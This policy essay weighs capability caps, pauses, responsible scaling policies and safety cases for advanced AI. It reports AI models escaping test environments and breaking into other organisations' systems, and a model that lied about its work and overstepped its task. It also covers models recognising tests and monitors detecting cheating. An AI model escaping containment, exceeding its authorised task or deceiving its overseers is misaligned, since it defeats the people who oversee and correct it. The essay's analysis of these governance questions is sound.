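A cap forbids new systems above a set level of capability but usually allows existing ones. Its supporters therefore have to believe the AI that exists when the cap begins is acceptable. Unless the cap is permanent, someone must also eventually decide to lift it. Both judgements could require the safety standard that a cap is meant to make unnecessary.

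### Existing models stay in use

Scher and colleagues write that their agreement would preserve access to "current, safe AI applications". They call these applications safe because millions of people had used them without a catastrophe, not because anyone had certified them.

The record has since worsened, and by September 2026 three American companies had admitted that their AI systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission. According to MeriTalk, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also reached four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered the real systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

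No inspector could have called these models "safe and controllable", to use Russell's phrase. But the argument for a cap requires only that people can survive and correct whatever goes wrong below it, and they did survive these break-ins. The incidents also support premise 1, because the companies' own precautions had failed during testing. But the incidents weaken the inference from a good record to a tolerable future, since a model that has already broken into one company might do more damage next time.

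Which models stay in use also depends on the date of the freeze. If governments had adopted MIRI's draft in 2025, the models of 2025 would have stayed in use, and each year of delay adds stronger ones. Miotti's ban on using models above the limit avoids this, but governments would then have to take away tools that many people depend on.

A freeze can also make faults harder to repair. Developers often correct a model's behaviour by training it further, and MIRI's draft allows this up to a post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 41 billion tokens, which should be plenty for a correction. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is stricter and would bar anyone from modifying or fine-tuning a system above 10^25 operations. A company that found a fault in a released model could withdraw the model or put filters around it, but apparently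 could not retrain it until the new department had rules in place.

All these break-ins began in tests, and a limit on training does not prevent testing. To measure how well a model can hack, testers have to let it try, so they need a test site it cannot escape. The draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book lets its governing council exempt safety evaluations from the training limits if the head of its agency deems them safe. In 2026, the agency head would have had difficulty deciding whether such tests were safe.

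### Pausing a training run until officials deem it safe

Under Article IV of the same treaty, governments have to report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, so an understaffed agency might let many runs go ahead unexamined. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, though governments can appeal against excessive delays.

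Once a run has started, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model. It can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, over "worrisome" signs until it decides that continuing is safe. Article IV does not define "worrisome" or "safe".

Suppose inspectors examine a model halfway through a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and find that it gives false answers when there are signs that nobody will check them. They order a pause. The developer changes the training data, and the false answers disappear from the inspectors' tests. The no-standard objection then applies on a small scale, because the inspectors have to decide whether the model has become honest or only better at recognising tests, and they have no agreed way to find out.

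The small scale makes the problem bearable, however. If the treaty sets its limit correctly, a model of that size is too weak to do irreversible harm, even if the inspectors misjudge its honesty. If they wrongly keep the run on hold, the world loses one medium-sized model. The agency can also hold a run indefinitely, so it never has to approve one it does not understand.

The council can also grant exemptions above the limit by a two-thirds vote, for activities such as medical technology, but these are riskier. A program that finds tumours in scans would probably cause no concern at any size. But a developer might apply to train a medical model that reads research papers, writes software and plans experiments, and such a model would effectively be general-purpose. The only protection would then be the opinion of the agency's head, because the limit would no longer guarantee that the model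 was weak.

### The exempt laboratory

Some supporters of a cap would let one developer exceed it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international laboratory with a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a compute limit, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the laboratory with a global compute cap and argues that the cap would let MAGIC's researchers study how to control powerful AI without racing anyone.

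MAGIC's staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose workings and limits people can understand. They would first try to build a provably safe system that matches existing models, and only then move slowly towards more capable ones. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Member states would share the benefits, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect the earliest benefits to come from narrow scientific tools similar to AlphaFold.

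Hausenloy and colleagues object to proposals that rely on auditing finished systems, because a system might improve rapidly during training. They want constant oversight and a way to abort a run at the first sign of a dangerous capability. Their proposed laboratory would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks and work in separate groups.

The plan depends on proofs of safety, but nobody has yet said what they would have to establish. Yudkowsky had asked Omohundro that question two years earlier. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer designs. They also point out that the research itself could be dangerous. If MAGIC's staff found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model and the method leaked, others could use it to make the largest models far more capable. MAGIC, set up to find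 the safety standard, could thus speed up the algorithmic progress that undermines the cap.

Critics of the exemption argue that it is hard to defend wherever the limit is set. If the limit is so low that crossing it is certainly harmless, governments will want to cross it for their own important projects, and it will be hard to explain why they may not. If the limit is high enough that crossing it might be disastrous, it is too dangerous for MAGIC to cross as well. Security guards and an international charter do not help if the danger is that the AI escapes control. Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal, left the laboratory out of his draft treaty.

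A supporter of MAGIC could answer that nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so it matters how many people are building systems that might be dangerous, and how fast. Suppose each training run above the limit has a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^50) if rival companies carry out 50 such runs, and about 5 per cent if a single laboratory carries out five.

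The exemption would then be much safer than no cap and much more dangerous than a cap without exemptions. MAGIC could reduce the risk further only if its staff could recognise a bad run in time, which would require the missing test. The answer therefore works as an argument against letting companies continue, but it gives supporters of a complete halt little reason to make an exception.

MIRI's possible conditions for lifting its proposed halt include a globally monitored project that proceeds "with due caution". MIRI would therefore accept something like MAGIC at the end of the halt, though it does not want a joint project to replace the halt.

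### What would end a halt

The March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The Act's ban on superintelligence has no end condition.

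In March 2026, Sanders had introduced another bill, S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed further laws. It covers any site that develops or runs AI at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or the dense electrical supply that racks of AI chips require.

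Twenty megawatts would power about 14,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. These chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 20 hours on MIRI's assumptions about speed. The bill would not stop a company from training whatever model it liked in an existing data centre, so it would slow the industry's growth without capping capability.

A statement from October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, and the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text.

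Scher and colleagues don't specify their end condition in detail, but they suggest several requirements. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also need the monitored project and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. They might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

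| End condition | Proposal | Who decides | Does it call for a safety standard? | Could it happen without one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term | The open letter of 2023 (at least six months) | The laboratories, or governments if they impose the pause | No | Yes, because time only has to pass |
| A regulator's rules | The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The new department | Yes, because the rules are supposed to ensure safe development | Yes, if the department adopts weak rules or rules about procedure only |
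| New legislation | S. 4214 | Congress and the president | Yes, because the government must find products "safe and effective" | Yes, if Congress leaves an agency to work out what "safe" means |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Statement on Superintelligence | The statement names nobody | Yes, in effect | Only if scientists agree without having a test they can write down |
| A research record plus other safeguards | Scher and colleagues | Governments, led by the United States and China | Yes, at least for judging methods of alignment | Only if governments accept success with weaker systems as enough |
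| None | The ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A later Congress, which could repeal the ban | No | Only by repeal, for any reason |

The conditions for ending a cap that are easiest to meet without a standard also give the least assurance. A six-month pause, for example, ends whether or not researchers have learned anything. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, but six months was very little time to solve a problem that Russell and MIRI had worked on for years.

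The condition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is easy to observe, but a government could manipulate it. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts in the department empty. One who wanted it to end could fill them quickly and have the department issue a few undemanding rules. For example, a clear rule could require every developer to submit the results of ten named tests without specifying which results are good enough. However, the sponsors want the department to approve systems before deployment, so its officials would face the objection that there is no standard to apply as soon as they received their first application.

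The words "safe and effective" in S. 4214 are familiar from American drug law. A company that wants to sell a drug names the illness the drug treats, and a trial shows whether patients get better and what side effects they have. A general-purpose AI system has no single use to test. The bill's sponsors also want approval to protect privacy, civil rights, working families and "the future of humanity", none of which a drug trial measures.

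Even a perfect safety test would not be enough to end this moratorium. The new laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public, and keep data centres from raising household electricity bills. They would have to let local communities reject data centres and ensure that building them creates union jobs. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, describes these laws as legislation to ensure "the safety and prosperity of the American people". One of the new laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. However, a later Congress could repeal the whole moratorium in a single sentence, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

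The Statement on Superintelligence replaces a test with expert judgement, which a survey could measure. But scientists would presumably want evidence before they agreed, and for a system that nobody has built, they would need a theory of why its good behaviour would last. They would also have to predict how its builders would act, since a sound method does not help if a company skips steps to save time.

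Public support is a separate question from expert agreement. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post sharing the statement, quoted a poll on advanced AI. Only 5 per cent of respondents supported fast, unregulated development, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it has been proven safe or, in some cases, ever. People who answer this way seem to be waiting for experts to establish that it is safe. But the statement would also let the public refuse a system that every expert thought safe, because they did not want to lose their jobs or be governed by its owners.

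MIRI's condition is the most demanding, and it is in tension with MIRI's own arguments. During a halt, researchers could build a track record only with existing models and new ones below the limit. Yudkowsky expects methods that work on weak systems to fail on much stronger ones, so by his reasoning years of success below the limit would be little evidence that the methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers would also need a theory of why their methods would keep working that other experts could check, and requiring one comes close to setting a safety standard.

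A permanent ban avoids this difficulty but gives up superintelligence even if somebody learns how to build it safely. Some of its supporters appear to want a shorter ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the American bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", in remarks carried by the Los Angeles Times.

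A halt might also end because it was failing. Scher and colleagues imagine world leaders who suspect that a secret project is close to superintelligence and have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They would then act without a standard, and in more of a hurry than if there had never been a halt.

### The precedent of gain-of-function research

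The United States has already lifted one halt on research without settling what made the research safe. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists alter a pathogen, for example to make it spread more easily. These experiments can help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but an accident could start one. In October 2014 the government stopped funding them for influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* reported that the decision followed several accidents at federal laboratories. In one, staff had improperly stored five potentially harmful agents on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research.

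NIH said the pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new government policy. Ending it did not require anyone to show that the experiments were safe. Over the next three years, a federal biosecurity board and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine debated the issues, and NIH says every step was open to the public.

On 19 December 2017, the health department published a framework for deciding which experiments to fund. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day, just over three years after it began. NIH director Francis Collins credited the two bodies with helping to create "rigorous policy that allows vital research to move forward".

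The framework was a condition for lifting the pause, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). An independent panel has to assess the safety, risks, benefits and ethics of any proposal to work with an especially dangerous pathogen before the health department considers it. The government was now judging experiments one at a time instead of giving one answer for all of them.

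CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts welcomed the framework, although some thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. The panel also had few chances to develop standards through practice, since a later NIH account mentions only two proposals that went through the review. The framework didn't settle the dispute, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

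The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could end in much the same way, with a review process instead of a standard. But a panel reviewing a virus experiment can consult records of laboratory accidents and compare the altered virus with natural relatives whose effects doctors have seen in patients. Its members also know how well a sealed laboratory with filtered air contains a virus. A panel reviewing the first AI system more capable than its reviewers would have no such records, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that AI companies do not yet know how well their own test sites contain a model.

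The American pause also applied only to federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could have continued. The episode is therefore evidence about how a halt ends, but not much evidence about how governments would enforce one.

### Whether a halt would produce the missing standard

MIRI's plan assumes that researchers would use the time to learn how to make advanced AI safe. In a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire, because researchers learn about alignment by trying methods on the newest models and seeing what goes wrong. During a pause, they would have to work with old models or rely on theory. She also feared that capability would jump when the pause ended, because chips and algorithms would have kept improving. If the available computing power doubled every year, for example, developers could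 suddenly train with 32 times as much after a five-year pause.

Matthew Barnett, another researcher, worried that a pause might never end. Once a government has made caution its policy, officials take the blame for any disaster if they lift a halt, but few people blame them for medicines that go uninvented if they keep it. But Bensinger, of MIRI, supported a long halt that year.

The gain-of-function pause is weak evidence against Barnett, since it ended after three years even though some experts still had questions. But scientists in established laboratories were pressing for their funding, and they could describe in detail the experiments they wanted to do. After a twenty-year halt in AI, few people might be left with the skills or commercial interest to press for its end.

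Belrose's point about old models is weaker now than it was in 2023. A halt then would have left researchers with GPT-4 and its contemporaries, while a halt in late 2026 would leave them with models that deceive testers and break out of test environments, which is much closer to the behaviour they need to understand. They could study these models for years without running out of material. But some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and a halt would keep researchers from seeing them.

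MIRI's restrictions on chip and algorithm research would reduce the jump that Belrose feared, though factories could still produce more chips of existing types. But the restrictions could also cover some interpretability research, so a halt strict enough to prevent a jump might slow the work it is meant to make time for.

Scher and colleagues describe alignment as a young field that has made little progress, and argue that a long pause would at least let people be careful. They write that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would want several years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

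The slow progress so far is evidence both for and against expecting researchers to find a safety standard during a halt. They have made little progress even with access to the newest models, so they might lose little without it. But that also makes it hard to see why a decade with older models would be enough. No country has ever halted AI development, so there is no direct evidence. The case for a halt is stronger if it does not depend on researchers finding the standard by a particular date.

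### Postponing the standard

The best defence of a cap is that governments need a safety standard only when they want to lift it. Under certification, an authority needs a standard as soon as a company applies to release a very capable system. Under a cap, the authority can refuse until one exists. The objection that there is no standard therefore applies only to ending the halt.

The defence also relies on a mistaken halt being easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to allow superintelligence. If governments stop AI development for ten years and then learn that it was never dangerous, they can let developers continue, but they may be unable to do anything about a dangerous superintelligence once someone has built it. Scher and colleagues prefer to prepare for a long halt partly for this reason, since leaders could shorten it if they became more confident.

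Reversing a mistaken halt would not bring back people who had died of illnesses that better AI might have helped cure. People would also have to recognize the mistake before they could reverse it. If the halt ends only when there is scientific consensus about systems that nobody is allowed to build, it could continue long after it had stopped being useful, because scientists could not gather the evidence they needed to agree.

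Lawmakers could guard against this by making the halt expire every five years unless governments renew it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty also has a five-year term, but it continues unless one of the governments withdraws. An AI halt that continued by default would stay in place while governments were uncertain, whereas if it expired by default, a single deadlocked vote could let developers resume knowing no more than before.

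Governments could also raise the limit in small steps. If they started at 10^24 FLOP and tripled the limit each time, they would pass Aguirre's 10^27 at the seventh step. If they watched each generation of models for two years before the next step, this would take about 14 years. At every step they would rely on experience with slightly weaker systems, which is the kind of evidence MIRI used to choose its limit. But that experience would be misleading once a system could hide its capabilities, because its record would look as good as those of earlier systems.

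## The opposite conclusion: write the standard and make progress conditional on it

Governments could loosen a cap step by step as they gain experience, or they could skip the initial halt and let developers keep building more capable systems, stopping only when a system is more dangerous than their precautions can handle. Supporters of this second approach agree that nobody yet has a safety standard for very capable systems. They expect researchers to write one as development continues, and they want developers to commit in advance to stopping if it isn't ready in time.

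### How a conditional promise works

Companies usually make this commitment in a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. An RSP therefore needs a capability threshold, a required safeguard and a promise to stop if the safeguard is missing.

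Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous their abilities are. If a test during training shows that a model has reached ASL-3, Anthropic can't continue training it until its security is good enough that private groups are unlikely to steal the model and a foreign government could do so only at significant expense.

A cap would treat every developer of that model alike, whereas an RSP would let a developer continue only if its security was strong. Above the threshold, an RSP works like certification, except that under a voluntary RSP the developer certifies itself.

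Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, explained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) which tests such a policy can rely on. He distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test when it would actually try. He thought testers could do capability evaluations reliably with careful engineering and some extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Nobody knew how to do safety evaluations reliably, and he expected that they would require examining a model's internals.

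Hubinger's plan therefore has two stages. While models are too weak to take over from humans, developers use capability evaluations to show this, and the safeguards mainly deal with theft and misuse. For models that might be capable of a takeover, companies would acknowledge in their policies that nobody knows what measurement could show such models to be safe. Hubinger wanted them to leave an "explicitly empty hole" for researchers to fill later. If the research came too late, developers would have to stop at the threshold and move resources from building larger models to understanding the ones they had.

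### The dispute of 2023

Hubinger was arguing against campaigners for a pause. He wrote that anyone who wants a pause presumably has in mind some condition for ending it, and could ask for that condition to go into an RSP. He considered a complete stop unrealistic, but thought the best route to one would still be an RSP with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet".

His political argument was that companies and governments give up future gains more readily than present ones. An RSP restricts models that nobody has built yet, so a company can accept it without withdrawing a product. Governments could then turn the promises of the more careful companies into law for the rest.

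Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar position, though he favoured a pause much more strongly. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built very powerful AI soon. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause on more capable general-purpose models, the hardware for training them and the algorithms for improving them. The pause would end when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before they went beyond that. He thought this cycle of pausing and advancing might last for decades.

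But most people did not share his views, and he worried about what a campaign for a pause would produce. He thought an American law that stopped training runs larger than any so far, until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risk, would probably be good, even without international enforcement. He thought it would be worse than nothing to get executive orders that did not restrict chips or algorithms and that the next president would probably cancel, because they might be followed by unusually fast progress and a more intense race.

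Even people who thought the danger was remote could support an RSP, since the condition for stopping would never arise if they were right. Karnofsky hoped to get broad agreement that some conditions would justify a pause, and then to argue about which ones. He did not think RSPs were enough without regulation.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the idea, agreed about regulation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that a very good, well-implemented RSP might cut the risk tenfold, because developers would probably see signs of dangerous abilities before anything catastrophic happened. He granted that a private company imposing a 1 per cent risk of extinction could hardly call itself responsible, and that a lasting global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further. He also noted that at the next level,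 ASL-4, Anthropic would need an affirmative argument for safety, which would "require novel science".

One reply to Christiano called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that much of the uncertainty about AI comes from how hard the underlying problem is. If alignment is easy, many developers will manage it without a policy. If it is extremely hard, a policy helps only if companies actually stop, perhaps for a very long time.

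The sharpest criticism came from Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) complained that companies had named dangerous abilities without stating how much risk they would accept. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides which harms it will tolerate and at what likelihood, then estimates the actual risk and adds precautions until the estimate is low enough. American nuclear rules, for example, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy had no such figure, so nobody could say whether its safeguards were sufficient.

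Campos wanted risk experts and forecasters to estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that a particular government would steal an ASL-3 model, and the chance that somebody would then use it to make a biological weapon. He pointed out that nuclear engineers started making such estimates in the 1970s, when they too had few accidents to learn from. But the engineers had data on reactor parts. AI forecasters have no equivalent, and would mostly be combining opinions. Their estimates would be useful because they would make a company's decisions easier to criticise, but they might still be badly wrong.

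Campos accepted this consequence. He wrote that the less people understand a system, the harder it is to claim that it is safe, and that a developer who cannot show the risk to be acceptable has failed. By that rule, no developer could go ahead with a very capable system now. He therefore used the standards of ordinary safety regulation to reach almost the same conclusion as supporters of a cap.

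Campos also attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. He thought the exception destroyed the commitment, because a company in a race can usually find a rival it considers more reckless than itself.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In early 2025, a commenter looking back at Hubinger's post doubted that the plan was working. Anthropic still had not written its requirements for ASL-4, about a year and a half after publishing the policy, and durable American regulation was unlikely. The commenter thought a company was unlikely to pause voluntarily until it had reached a reasonable level of safety, and wanted the slogan changed to cover only RSPs imposed by regulation.

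Anthropic, which had published the first RSP, soon bore this out. In February 2026, it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge because of competition, not because it had found the old safeguards unnecessary. Karnofsky had worried in 2023 that badly designed rules might take the most careful people out of AI development and leave it to the least careful, and a company that stops alone runs the same risk.

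This is a serious problem for the conditional position, since a promise to stop matters only when stopping requires a sacrifice, and the sacrifice is greatest when rivals are close. It is less of a problem for a conditional law, which would bind the rivals too.

### What OpenAI's decisions in 2026 were based on

In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes successful attempts more likely. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, until smaller runs had provided "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra*. It had not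 said beforehand how much evidence would be enough.

On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, got through a gap in the restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff had 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false and were otherwise expected to pause the work, so OpenAI missed its own deadline if this alert counted as serious.

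OpenAI made a separate decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. It had planned to release the model in October, but on 28 September said it would not. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

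| Decision | What had to be in place | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in August | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| Hold on the largest run in August | More evidence of alignment, of no stated amount | OpenAI |
| Pause in September | Additional safeguards | OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Honest reports to users, and staying within the authorised task | OpenAI's safety staff |

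The last decision is the best evidence that tests of behaviour can stop a model. Jain's staff didn't need a definition of safety to see that the new model lied about its work more often than the old one. This comparison is a practical test, but a model can pass it by being no worse than its predecessor, and the predecessor here, GPT-6 Astra, was hardly reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

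A company also has commercial reasons not to sell an assistant that misreports its work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision to pull the model as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also planned to train later models from the same base. The decision shows that the company will withhold a faulty product, which is easier than giving up a model that works well but might be dangerous.

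### Safety cases before training

On the day OpenAI shelved the model, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed a more general condition, that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (2026) reports that Altman explained the change by arguing that RSPs and similar policies had concentrated on releasing finished models. But the incidents of 2026 had happened during training and testing.

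*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The team that wants to train a model has to show how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior staff, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims.

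Some of these requirements are easy to check, such as whether somebody wrote the dissenting report. Others could include a number. For example, OpenAI wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set levels that would block a run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

The conclusion of a safety case is much harder to inspect. The case has to establish that the system is "acceptably safe", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing unacceptable risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a similar requirement from Anthropic, which would have to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals in its more dangerous models to "acceptable levels". In each case somebody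 still has to decide what is acceptable, which was Campos's complaint in 2023.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications. In November it added that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depended heavily on keeping models contained during training (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A safety case built mainly on containment must prove that the model can't escape even if it is misaligned, but OpenAI's models had escaped several times that year.

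Outsiders have begun to check some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo is to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether red-teaming can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

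### Limits that rise with the evidence

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed limits for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), it called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and said developers should pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI had made a similar proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that an international authority inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power and test it against safety standards. OpenAI said then that how to make superintelligence safe was an open research question.

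The new proposal is more definite about both the threshold and the test. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error, and perplexity is the exponential of that error, so a developer could estimate before a large training run whether the model would cross the threshold. Developers can't forecast scores on tests of hacking or scientific skill in this way.

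Nobody knows which perplexity value corresponds to a dangerous model, which is the same weakness MIRI pointed out in scaling laws. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor the model. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning before it cheats is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. Testers could put a model in a thousand situations where it is likely to cheat and measure what share of the cheating the monitor detects.

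This partly answers the no-standard objection, because a regulator could require a detection rate without defining safe behaviour in general. But the rate covers only kinds of misbehaviour that the testers have thought of and can recognise. OpenAI also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so the test may get less reliable at the higher thresholds, where regulators would need it most.

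Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* (2026) reports that Altman conceded this was a high-level idea and that "the details will matter a lot". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called on developers to agree on what improvements in monitoring they would need before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI wants shared standards partly because its September pause hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic had almost the same reason for abandoning its own rules.

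### Whose standard the law enforces

Some laws already make company promises binding. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is still based on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself.

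An inspector can enforce such a law without a safety standard by comparing what a company did with what it promised. If OpenAI promises to run a test before release and doesn't, it has broken its promise, whatever the test would have found. Such a law makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore a commitment, but a company can limit its obligations by promising little. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

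Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027. An independent overseer would be freer than OpenAI's own staff to refuse approval, and a joint body could stop companies from competing by lowering their standards, but both would still need to know what to require.

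### A cap with a certificate as the way through

Anthony Aguirre's proposal of September 2026, which Marcus quoted in his criticism of the Sanders–Casar bill, combines the two approaches. The developer of a system near or beyond the frontier would have to show "with high assurance" that its means of control were sufficient, and get an independent authority to agree.

Aguirre's line at the frontier is a cap because developers are forbidden to cross it by default. To get permission, a developer has to convince an authority that a particular system will stay under control, which is a form of certification. Aguirre therefore needs a safety standard only to allow a developer to cross the line.

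Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty along similar lines in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Above a threshold of training compute, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and how they run their projects. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The main difference is the burden of proof. Aguirre requires the developer to show high assurance before proceeding, whereas under the treaty a pause seems to depend on the institutes finding against the developer. An inconclusive audit would therefore stop a system under Aguirre's proposal but not under the treaty.

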